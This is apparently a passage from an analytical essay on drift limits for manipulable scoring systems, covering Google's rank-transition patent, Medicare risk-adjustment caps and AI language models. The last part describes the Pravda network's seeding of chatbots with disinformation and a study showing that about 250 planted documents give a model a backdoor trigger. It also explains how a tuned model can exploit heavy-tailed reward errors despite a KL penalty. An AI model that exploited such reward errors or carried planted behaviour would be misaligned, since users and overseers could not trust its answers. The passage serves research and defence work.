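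If the owner's benefit is proportional to the places she gains, she loses the equivalent of 20 days at the full improvement under the delayed response, and 42 days under the negative response. That is only 5% or 12% of a year's benefit. But if Google removes her site after 60 days, she loses about a third of the benefit under the delayed response and about 70% under the negative one. The method therefore hurts people who set up disposable sites much more than people who can wait. Delays have the same effect in the theory of patient agents.

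### What a site owner can learn by testing

An owner who tests one change at a time will misread the negative response if she looks too early. On day 10 her page is at position 72, so she thinks the links have hurt it and removes them. If the same formula governs the removal, the page climbs to position 28 by day 20, because undoing an improvement also moves the rank the wrong way at first. Removing the links now seems to have helped, but the page slides back to 50 over the following weeks.

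She can avoid this mistake by leaving the page alone until its rank settles. If nothing else has changed, the final rank shows how the links affected it. But a 70-day wait allows her only five tests a year, compared with 52 if she tested weekly. If she still makes a new change every week, about ten transitions will overlap, and she won't know which change caused which movement.

The shopkeeper could test faster by changing half her pages, leaving the other half alone and comparing their average ranks. The patent makes this harder because the search engine can use the same transition function for every page on a site or server, or for pages with the same author or design. The ranks of all her pages might then be misleading in the same way. A spammer could average out such differences across dozens of unrelated sites, which a shopkeeper with one site couldn't do.

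An owner who knew the function and its constants could work out the target rank without waiting. For the delayed response, rearranging the equation gives

$$R = P + \frac{1}{k_1}\left(\frac{d^2P}{dt^2} + k_2\frac{dP}{dt}\right)$$

In practice, small errors would make a calculation from daily positions unreliable. With the constants above, a one-place movement lasting one day could shift the estimate by 200 places. She would get a better estimate by fitting the whole curve to several weeks of data, unless the search engine picked the function at random, which the patent also allows.

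### Watching how the owner reacts

The patent's other purpose is to identify manipulators by their reactions. A spammer who sees no improvement may add more keywords or links. One whose page falls in rank may undo her latest changes, particularly if she has an angry client. Because the search engine controls when the published rank falls or stalls, it can check whether changes to the page and its links follow.

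If the evidence is suggestive but below a threshold, the search engine can vary the page's rank more sharply or add noise to it, then watch for another reaction. Once the evidence passes the threshold, the search engine lowers the page's rank and can also treat the whole site, the domain or the links as spam.

A single reaction is weak evidence of manipulation. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a million pages are manipulated, and that during a dip 60% of manipulators undo a recent change, compared with 10% of other owners, who do so for unrelated reasons. One dip would flag 6,000 manipulated pages and 99,000 innocent ones. If the search engine required the same reaction in three separate dips, it would flag 2,160 manipulated pages and 990 innocent ones, so almost a third of the flagged pages would still be innocent.

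Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes that honest owners don't react to their rank. A shopkeeper who rewrites her page for her customers, sees it fall and restores the old version behaves just like the spammer. Repeating the test doesn't separate them, since both will react again. The method detects people who respond to their rank, including many honest business owners.

A rival might also be able to fake the reaction, because the ranking factors include links from other sites, which a page's owner doesn't control. The rival could buy links to the page, cancel them when its rank falls, and repeat this until the owner seems to be responsible.

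### A fixed rule with a slow output

The method resembles a drift limit, and one of the patent's claims keeps each published rank within a set amount of the previous one, like the cap on a lender's model. But a drift limit restricts changes to the rule that turns a page's features into a rank. In the patent's method, that rule can stay fixed and produces the target rank immediately, while only the published rank moves slowly or misleadingly.

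If Google instead limited how fast its ranking rule could change, a page whose owner bought links would still jump from rank 50 to rank 10 at once, because the existing rule already rewards links. The patented method slows that jump. A similar delay might have hindered the German loan officers who kept changing an application until it passed.

A transition function would only delay the damage in a case like the broker's furniture loans. Suppose Google retrained its ranking rule on data that someone had planted, and the new rule rewarded a worthless feature. The visible effect would take a few weeks to appear, but the rule would already have changed in full, and every page with that feature would eventually benefit. Only a limit on changes to the rule, or on the influence of the planted data, would reduce the damage.

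### Costs for searchers and honest owners

According to the patent, a change in rank may also come from legitimate improvements. The transition starts before the search engine has determined whether the change is legitimate, so searchers also have to wait for better pages. In the example, a page that deserves position 10 spends about 20 days below its old position of 50, where few people will find it. Information that matters only for a few weeks might never reach the people who need it. If the same function applies to falling ranks, a page that has become worse will also stay too high for weeks, unless the search engine makes an exception.

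Honest owners may also undo good work. If the shopkeeper restores her old page after the dip, she and her customers lose the better version. The search engine could reduce this harm by using the negative response only on pages it already suspects, but it would then collect less evidence about everyone else.

The method also depends partly on secrecy. An owner who knows that a fall may be temporary can leave her page alone for 70 days. The search engine then has no reaction to observe, and her page gets the full target rank unless some other check catches her. Professional spammers are more likely than shopkeepers to have read the patent, so its publication may leave the method working mainly against people it was not meant to catch. Random timing keeps some of the uncertainty, and the delay still postpones the gains of someone who knows about it.

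Google does rely on secrecy to fight spam more generally. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of Search, in which she says that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". She was objecting to a court order that would make Google share data with competitors, including its spam scores. Her argument doesn't bear on whether Google uses rank transitions.

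### What is known about its use

Google's most direct comment on the patent came in May 2013, in the video *What's the latest SEO misconception*. Matt Cutts, then head of Google's web spam team, described a patent on watching how people change their pages after an update. He didn't name it, but Slawski identifies it as this one in *Avoiding Misinformation from Search Related Patents*. Cutts complained that some publishers had read about the patent and felt like giving up, and he warned that a patent's publication "doesn't mean that Google's currently using that technology".

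Cutts's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Google used the patent. In *Google's Matt Cutts*, the trade journalist Barry Schwartz reported that Cutts had given the patent as an example of one "currently not built into the ranking algorithm", which is a stronger claim than Cutts made. Practitioners noticed this at the time, and one quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Cutts Say Search Flux Not Meant To Trick SEOs* (2013) observed that Cutts had not flatly denied using the patent.

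Cutts came closer to the patent's idea later that year, in a podcast that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts* (2013) transcribed. He said Google had many algorithms "specifically designed to frustrate spammers", and sometimes hinted to people a week or two in advance that their site would drop. So Google was willing to use timing to discourage spammers, but a warning before a penalty differs from the patent's misleading response to an owner's change, and Cutts didn't mention watching how people reacted.

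In 2015, Google took months to roll out an update to Panda, the part of its ranking system that judged the quality of sites. According to Search Engine Land's *Google*, John Mueller of Google attributed the slow pace to technical reasons and denied that it was meant to confuse people, though he was speaking only about that update.

The patents are little evidence that Google used the method. Slawski points out that Google first applied in 2005 and may never have used it, or may have since replaced it. He adds that outsiders often can't tell whether a search engine uses a process with so few visible signs. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covers search, was also wary of reading the patent as a description of Google's system. In Search Engine Land's *Patent*, he noted that the patent lists stuffing keywords into meta tags, a kind of hidden page label, as a spam technique, although Google didn't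 use those tags for ranking.

Some people have tried to detect the transition from outside, though this is difficult. In Search Engine Journal's *What Is Rank Transition & What Does It Mean for SEO*, the consultant Jenn Mathews describes a property company's site whose average position became stable about 90 days after a redesign, which she attributes to the patented transition. But the redesign also added more than 500 new pages, and she had no unchanged site for comparison. Search engines may take months to assess that much new material, and competitors' pages change in the meantime, so the site's position might have stabilised at the same time without any transition function.

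## Limits on risk-score growth in United States Medicare

Medicare is the United States government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. It pays insurers and groups of doctors more when their patients appear sicker, and its rules limit how fast some of these payments can change. Medicare publishes these limits in advance, whereas Google's patent depended partly on keeping spammers uncertain. The organisations subject to the limits are often large, and many have the resources to wait.

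### From a diagnosis to a payment

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) reports on the programme to Congress every year. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), private plans covered 55% of eligible people in 2025 and will receive about $615 billion in 2026.

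If every member brought in the same payment, insurers would gain by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore predicts what each member will cost. It fits a regression to claims from traditional Medicare, using one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending:

$$y_i = a_i + \sum_j \beta_j d_{ij} + e_i$$

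Here $y_i$ is the cost of person $i$, and $a_i$ is an amount for age, sex and similar characteristics. The variable $d_{ij}$ is 1 if the person's records include condition $j$ and 0 if they don't, $\beta_j$ is the extra cost that goes with that condition, and $e_i$ is the part of the cost the model can't predict. Dividing the predicted cost by the average gives a risk score, and the insurer's payment rises with the score.

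MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. Medicare paid the insurer $6,726 a year based on his age and sex, and a diagnosis of diabetes without complications raised the total to $8,010. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, the payment rose by another 45%, to $11,630, whether or not the man needed more care.

The model relies on recorded diagnoses, which may not include every illness a patient has. Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly earn money from procedures, so they have little reason to record every chronic condition. When they leave one out, the regression attributes its cost to the patient's other characteristics and diagnoses, so the amounts it assigns to those are too high. An insurer that records everything then collects the inflated amounts for more conditions. Medicare can therefore overpay even when every diagnosis is true. Economists call the practice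 upcoding, while MedPAC uses the more neutral term coding intensity. MedPAC chose that term because it can't separate thorough record-keeping from fraud.

To find diagnoses, insurers send nurses to members' homes for health assessments and pay staff to search medical charts for conditions that doctors didn't report. In the 2022 records, MedPAC found 5.7 million conditions that appeared only in a health assessment and 9.0 million that appeared only in a chart review, with no other sign of treatment that year. These two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023.

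Some evidence suggests that the extra records don't reflect extra illness. MedPAC cites a working paper by Meyers and colleagues on doctors who joined practices owned by large companies. The risk scores of these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25% within two years, but the patients used no more care, and scores based on their prescriptions didn't rise. MedPAC also cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, which used medical records and laboratory results. It found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but Kronick and colleagues found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and one stage of kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes was an exception, since the laboratory results showed that it was more common in private plans.

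CMS fits the model to traditional Medicare claims, so an insurer's extra diagnoses raise its own payments without entering the data used to set the value of each diagnosis. Because insurers' data are already excluded, slowing changes to the model can only affect how long insurers profit from its current weaknesses.

### Measuring the extra payments

Different people choose private plans and traditional Medicare, so comparing the average scores of the two groups doesn't show how much upcoding there is. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at whole counties as private plans gained members. When people switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan, the county's residents and their illnesses stay the same. If the average score of all its Medicare patients rises, the private plans are probably recording more diagnoses.

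If private plans record scores 6% higher for the same people, a county's average score would be 1.2% above its true level with 20% of patients in private plans, and 1.8% above with 30%. Geruso and Layton used such changes in county averages to estimate that private plans generate scores 6 to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which covered the working paper, reported that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors.

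MedPAC projects that scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 because of coding. The law requires CMS to cut all private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never used its power to cut them further. After that cut, scores remain about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion. In total, MedPAC expects Medicare to pay $76 billion more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Most of that, $57 billion, is due to members who would have cost less than their scores predict even without extra coding.

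The 5.9% reduction is the same for every plan, however much the plan exaggerates. A plan that records no more than traditional Medicare is underpaid by 5.9%, while one that records 20% more is still overpaid by 12.9%. Plans also keep 94% of the extra payment for each additional diagnosis.

These estimates are disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2%. When it set payments for 2027, CMS also concluded that the 5.9% reduction was sufficient. The MedPAC commission, however, reports that several recent academic studies found slightly more coding intensity than it did. The disagreement affects how much money is at stake but not the direction of the incentive.

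### A 3% cap for groups of doctors

An accountable care organisation, or ACO, is a group of doctors, hospitals or both that is responsible for the cost of treating a set of patients in traditional Medicare. If the patients cost less than a benchmark, the ACO keeps part of the saving. Some ACOs must also repay part of any loss. CMS raises the benchmark when the patients' risk scores rise, so an ACO can earn more by recording more diagnoses.

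To limit this, CMS counts risk-score growth only up to 3%. MedPAC describes this as a limit on annual growth, but when CMS (2023) introduced a matching cap for each ACO's region, it measured growth from a benchmark year and described the two caps as symmetrical. This implies that the 3% limit applies to total growth since the benchmark year. An annual limit of 3% would instead allow almost 16% over five years.

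A hypothetical ACO has 10,000 patients and a benchmark of $12,000 per patient, and it keeps half of any savings. Better recording of diagnoses raises its risk score by 8%, although its patients are no sicker. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, leaving out demographic changes, minimum thresholds and other adjustments.

| | No extra recording | 8% more, with the cap | 8% more, without a cap |
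|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 120.0 | 123.6 | 129.6 |
| Actual spending | 116.0 | 116.0 | 116.0 |
| Savings | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| ACO's half | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 |

The cap reduces the gain from extra recording from $4.8 million to $1.8 million. The ACO has no reason to raise its risk score by more than 3%, but it keeps the full reward for the first 3%. Because CMS measures growth from a fixed starting point, the ACO can't avoid the cap by waiting, as a patient broker can when a lender caps each update separately.

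The cap limits the score that CMS uses for payment, not the model, so the regression gives each diagnosis the same value as before. In this respect the cap resembles the method in Google's patent. An insurer in Medicare Advantage that reports the same conditions faces no such cap.

A growth cap can also reward incomplete records at the start. An ACO benefits when its score rises, so it has a reason to record fewer diagnoses during the benchmark period and more afterwards. Weitzman's enterprise had a similar reason to hold back. The cap limits the profit from doing this to 3% of the benchmark.

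### When the patients really are sicker

CMS can't tell from the growth of a score whether patients became sicker or doctors became more thorough. Suppose the patients in the example really do become 8% sicker and their care costs 8% more, or $125.3 million. Without the cap, the benchmark would rise to $129.6 million and the ACO would receive $2.2 million. With the cap, the ACO overspends its benchmark by $1.7 million, so it loses its bonus and may owe Medicare money, although it is just as efficient as before.

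CMS has changed the cap twice to reduce such problems. It originally applied a separate 3% cap to each type of Medicare enrolment, such as enrolment for kidney failure. It then replaced these limits with one cap for all types combined (Healthcare Purchasing News, *CMS finalizes changes to Medicare Shared Savings Program*). NAACOS (2022), an association of ACOs, lists the change among the rules for 2023.

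Suppose 10% of an ACO's spending is on patients with kidney failure, whose scores rise by 12%, while the other patients' scores rise by 1%. With a separate 3% cap for each group, CMS would credit the ACO with an increase of 1.2%. With a single 3% cap, it credits the full 2.1%, because that is below the cap. The single cap helps ACOs with a few very ill patients, but it also lets an ACO inflate its score by concentrating on whichever patients are easiest to code.

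The second change caps risk-score growth in the ACO's region. CMS updates an ACO's benchmark partly using growth in risk-adjusted regional spending. If costs and recorded risk both rise by 6% across the region, risk-adjusted growth is zero. An ACO with the same increases would see its benchmark rise by only 3%, because its own cap limits risk growth to 3%. If CMS also caps the region's risk growth at 3%, the remaining regional cost growth is about 2.9%, and the ACO's benchmark rises by the full 6%. In practice, regional growth is only part of the formula, so the correction is smaller. The regional cap applies to agreements that began in 2024 or later. Under CMS's *Shared Savings and Losses and Assignment Methodology Specifications*, the ACO's own cap also depends on when its agreement began.

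These amendments suggest that the original cap was hurting some ACOs with complex patients. There is less evidence that it prevented extra recording. MedPAC finds that ACOs code less intensively than private plans and mentions the cap as one reason. But it also notes that chart reviews and insurers' own health assessments exist only in Medicare Advantage, so ACOs might well record less even without a cap. CMS found that coding in traditional Medicare became more intensive between 2019 and 2024, while payment arrangements such as ACOs were spreading. Neither comparison shows how many ACOs reached the 3% cap, or how much more they would have recorded if CMS had paid for it.

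### Three years to replace a model

CMS can also reduce the reward for recording a diagnosis by changing its risk model. In 2024 it began replacing version 24 of the model with version 28 (V28). V28 removes some diagnoses that private plans record much more often than traditional Medicare does, and restricts the value of others. One it removes is angina, a type of chest pain, which the plans with the most intensive coding had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare.

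Under V28, CMS still pays plans for diabetes diagnoses, but it pays the same amount for all three levels of diabetes, so plans no longer gain by making the disease look worse. Private plans had reported diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare, and diabetes without complications less often. However, a plan now receives no more for a diabetic member with serious complications unless the model accounts for them in some other way. Equal payment is close to Frankel and Kartik's advice to give manipulable data less weight than an ordinary fit would. Geruso had recommended the same for Medicare in 2015, according to UT News.

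V28 had the largest effect on the insurers with the highest coding intensity. In 2024, it reduced coding intensity by an average of 23.3 percentage points for insurers that had been more than 25% above traditional Medicare, and by 8.5 points for those 15 to 20% above. For insurers up to 10% below traditional Medicare, it changed coding intensity by only 1.6 points. The 5.9% reduction, by contrast, is the same for all insurers. But V28's effect could vary widely between similar insurers. MedPAC describes three that were 14.5 to 14.9% above traditional Medicare under the old model and 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% above under V28.

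CMS phased in V28 over three years. It calculated each member's score under both the old model and V28 and took a weighted average, with V28 weighted at 33% in 2024, 67% in 2025 and 100% in 2026, as the actuarial firm Wakely (2025) explains. Shapiro (2025) confirmed to insurers in *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* that the move to 100% would go ahead.

The phase-in was meant to keep payments stable. HHS (2023), the department that includes CMS, said it followed earlier practice and that the changes would keep the programme "strong and viable". According to EY's *CMS issues CY 2024 Medicare Advantage rate announcement* (2023), CMS lengthened the timetable after hearing from plans and providers, so the organisations that would lose money from the changes influenced how long they took.

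### What the slow repair was worth

Suppose a diagnosis was worth $3,000 a year under the old model and is worth nothing under V28. An insurer that reported it for one member received $2,000 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The phase-in therefore gave the insurer the equivalent of one more year's payment for a diagnosis that CMS had already decided to remove. It also delayed higher payments to plans whose members had conditions that V28 values more highly.

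MedPAC estimates that V28 would have reduced coding intensity by 8.8 percentage points if CMS had applied it in full in 2024. The actual reduction was 2.9 points. The table uses MedPAC's figures for the first four numeric columns. The last column is a rough comparison of how far scores exceeded traditional Medicare after the 5.9% reduction with how far they would have exceeded it under V28 alone.

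| Year | Weight on V28 | Excess in scores | Excess if V28 had applied in full | Payments due to coding | Part due to the phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 33% | 14% | 9% | $33 billion | $21 billion |
| 2025 | 67% | 12% | 9% | $28 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | 100% | 10% | 10% | $22 billion | 0 |

On these figures, replacing the model slowly cost Medicare about $36 billion over two years. That is probably too high if CMS leaders are right that MedPAC overstates coding differences. The calculation also assumes that insurers would have recorded the same diagnoses under a sudden change. CMS forecast that V28 would save just over $7.6 billion in 2024, whereas the same rough method gives about $12 billion for the first third of the change. In January 2026, the department's inspector general announced a review of whether CMS had achieved the savings it forecast (*Trends, Patterns,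 and Key Comparisons Related to CMS HCC Risk Adjustment*).

Even a much lower figure would support the point that a slow repair benefits those who exploit the old model. CMS had identified the diagnoses that were open to heavy recording, but it kept paying for them at a declining rate during the phase-in. This protected insurers from a sudden loss of income but did not protect Medicare from manipulation.

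It is harder to judge whether they needed that protection. Insurers pass on part of their payments as extra benefits, such as dental care and lower charges, so a sudden cut could have harmed members. But insurers reduced their bids, the prices they quote for standard Medicare cover, from about 98% of traditional Medicare's costs in 2024 to 95% in 2026, and the money available for extra benefits stayed at a record level of about $222 per member per month. This suggests that insurers could absorb more than they claimed, but they had three years to adjust, and an immediate change might have gone worse.

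A long timetable also gives insurers time to find other profitable diagnoses. MedPAC had expected this, because coding intensity grew faster when CMS phased in an earlier model between 2014 and 2016. The first data for V28 were better than MedPAC had predicted, with a gap of 8.8 points between the two models in 2024 instead of 6.9. But MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for insurers adapting to V28, so the real figure could be higher.

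### Keeping the same model for 2027

CMS then proposed refitting V28, which relies on spending data from 2019, for 2027 using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. After objections from the industry, it kept the old version to give the market more time to adjust. In its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS conceded that "payment accuracy declines the longer a model ages" and added that a longer wait makes the eventual change more disruptive for insurers.

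By its figures, the refitted model would have lowered risk scores by about 3.3%, after the usual correction for growth in traditional Medicare's scores. The main reason is that doctors in traditional Medicare now record more diagnoses. When they start to record mild cases as well as serious ones, the average extra cost associated with each diagnosis falls, so a refitted model assigns it a lower value. The proposed model would have cut the values for lung and kidney conditions by about 14%. ACOs that record more diagnoses therefore help lower the later value of a diagnosis, which is the opposite effect of the broker's furniture loans. By keeping the old fit, CMS also kept the higher values for these conditions.

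The delay did keep one distortion out of the model. In 2024, traditional Medicare spent unusually large amounts on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Only about 56,000 patients had extremely high spending, but the refitted model would have raised the value of skin conditions by 42.9%. CMS has since reduced prices for these products, and when it tested the model with prices 90% lower, the increase was 9.5%. Under the refitted model, an insurer could have profited from recording more skin conditions because of a spending surge that was already ending.

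But CMS could have avoided this without freezing the whole model. It had already run the version with corrected prices, which lowered average scores in private plans by only a further 0.1%. Most of the difference between the old and new models was therefore unrelated to skin substitutes.

CMS acted faster to restrict which diagnoses count, without waiting for a new model. From 2027, it will ignore most diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a specific visit or treatment, with an exception for members who change insurer. The rule's effect will depend on how many of the excluded diagnoses insurers can match to a visit. One commenter warned CMS that insurers might simply convert unlinked records into linked ones.

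## Language models trained on text that others can plant

A language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish web pages can therefore try to change its answers, much as the broker uses furniture loans to change the lender's model. Whether a drift limit would help depends on how the planted text gets into the answers.

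Planted text can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. The first is through training, when the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the training text better. A page used in training can influence answers long after its owner has taken it down. The second is through web search. Most chatbots can search the web when a user asks a question, and the pages they retrieve become part of the model's input. A page that went online this morning could change an answer this afternoon, even if the developer had frozen the weights permanently. Limiting how fast the weights change therefore doesn't protect against planted search results, just as it didn't protect against applicants who borrowed savings for a week.

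### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* reports that those articles spread just 207 false claims. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

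NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about each of 15 false claims from the network, posing in turn as a neutral user, someone who assumed the claim was true, and someone who wanted to write propaganda. According to the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no real response.

An academic study from the same spring, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports much lower rates. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the false claim.

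The researchers criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of its prompts, and for counting some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard replies that its prompts are realistic because some users want to confirm what they already believe and others want help with propaganda.

Later tests also disagree. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard on claims from Russia, China and Iran. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports a test in which the think tank Demos used 50 stories from a Russian organisation under European sanctions.

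| Test | Questions | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, including requests for propaganda | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | 13 prompts, three of them on widely debunked claims | 5% |
| NPR, 2026 | 15 recent claims, in neutral and leading forms | about 25%, including muddled answers |
| Demos in Lasi.lv, 2026 | 50 stories from one sanctioned organisation | 17% |
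| GDI, 2026 | Topics with almost no mainstream coverage | about 70%, including answers with a warning |

The tests count failures differently, so the table can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse. The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread.

### Where planted text has little competition

In the academic study, 14 of the 34 links to Pravda sites appeared in responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 in responses to prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, and not because the network has successfully manipulated the chatbots.

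These two explanations are hard to separate because planted text should work best in a data void, just as the broker had the most influence over a rare feature. The researchers expected successful manipulation to show up across all kinds of prompts, but an organisation with limited influence would do better to concentrate on topics that nobody else covers. The researchers accept that someone may create a void deliberately.

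Their results suggest that planted text has much less effect where honest text is plentiful. All six chatbots in NPR's test rejected the false claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, an event that news organisations had covered widely. By contrast, when GDI asked whether Russia had taken a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, one of Mistral's answers was yes, based on a claim by the Russian defence ministry. The same model gave very different answers when GDI repeated the question.

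Coverage also varies by language. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes a test in which journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene.

### Defences for text that arrives by search

Most of this evidence concerns search. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late April 2026 on claims that had appeared since January. When they wrote as typical users, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers, and all three cited Russian state media or Pravda sites. Because the claims were at most four months old, Claude almost certainly got them from its searches, not its weights.

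Marchl and colleagues describe a sharp increase over earlier audits, but with only three such answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 38%. They suggest that Claude may have been doing less work per question to save computing power. An outside researcher told them that news articles about the Pravda network might also have raised its sites in search results by linking to them. Limiting drift in the model's weights would not address either possible cause.

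Blocking the sites doesn't solve the problem either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, and the number of answers whose search results contained those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports a similar result from NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same claims from other unreliable sources.

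The closest equivalent to a drift limit here would be a delay before a new page can affect answers, much like the delay Google patented for changes in search rank. This would give fact-checkers time to respond before a false claim reached users. The delay would be a serious drawback, though, because people use search to find out what has just happened. It also wouldn't help with a claim so obscure that nobody checks it.

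Chatbots used to decline to answer some questions, which was a cruder version of this defence. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that in August 2024 they declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions and repeated false claims in 18% of cases. A year later, with live web access, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35%. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals may account for roughly half of the overall increase.

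A tight limit on how fast a model's weights can change could make search results more dangerous. NPR reports that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Under a tight limit, the model would also absorb those corrections slowly, while still receiving new false claims through search.

### A few hundred documents in the training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, investigated how much planted text it takes to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data. The behaviour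 they chose was harmless, with the trigger making the model produce nonsense.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. With the standard amount of training data for each size, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success in these experiments depended almost entirely on the number of documents. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted examples in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant.

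No honest document contains the trigger, so nothing in the training data contradicts what the model learns about it from the 250 planted documents. In effect, the attacker creates a data void and fills it. By contrast, someone who wants to change a model's answers about a major war has to compete with a vast amount of honest writing. It is therefore misleading to compare the 250 documents with the Pravda network's output in 2024, which was about 14,000 times as many articles. Centrum.cz's news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* goes too far when it presents the result as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

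A drift limit does little during initial training, which starts from random weights and so has no earlier model to stay close to. The developer could apply a limit when later updating the model with new text, but this would also slow repairs. When Souly and colleagues trained backdoored models further on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had introduced it. Limiting such updates would probably make a backdoor last longer.

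### The penalty on moving away from a reference model

Developers already use a drift limit during fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with a high predicted reward. Because those predictions are never perfect, the developer usually also penalises the assistant for drifting from a reference model, normally the assistant as it was before this training.

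The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference model gives answer $y$ to a question with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the tuned model gives it with probability $\pi(y)$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In words, take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, take the logarithm, and average over the answers that the tuned model gives. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and becomes large if the tuned model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. The developer chooses the model that maximises

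$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain, the main purpose is to keep the model close to the kind of answers for which the reward predictions are reliable.

Suppose the reference model answers a question "no" 99% of the time and "yes" 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best tuned model gives the two answers equally often if "yes" earns 4.6 more reward than "no", and says "yes" 99% of the time if the difference is 9.2. With $\beta = 2$, both differences would have to be twice as large. A small error in the reward therefore has little effect on an answer the reference model was confident about, but a large enough error can still reverse it.

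The penalty limits changes to the probabilities of the model's answers, not to its weights. It measures total movement from a fixed starting point, as Medicare's 3% cap on doctors' groups appears to do, so a manipulator can't get round it by waiting. It loses this advantage if the developer uses each new version as the reference for the next, because the model can then move a little further every time. The penalty also preserves what the reference model has already learned, so if planted text affected the initial training, the effect is harder to remove by fine-tuning.

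### When the reward has extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely. They write the predicted reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty fails depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

A tuned model can exploit a heavy tail by behaving like the reference model nearly all the time and occasionally giving an answer that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. The table shows an invented example in which the chance that the reference model gives an answer with a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. In every case the tuned model raises its average reward by at least about 10.

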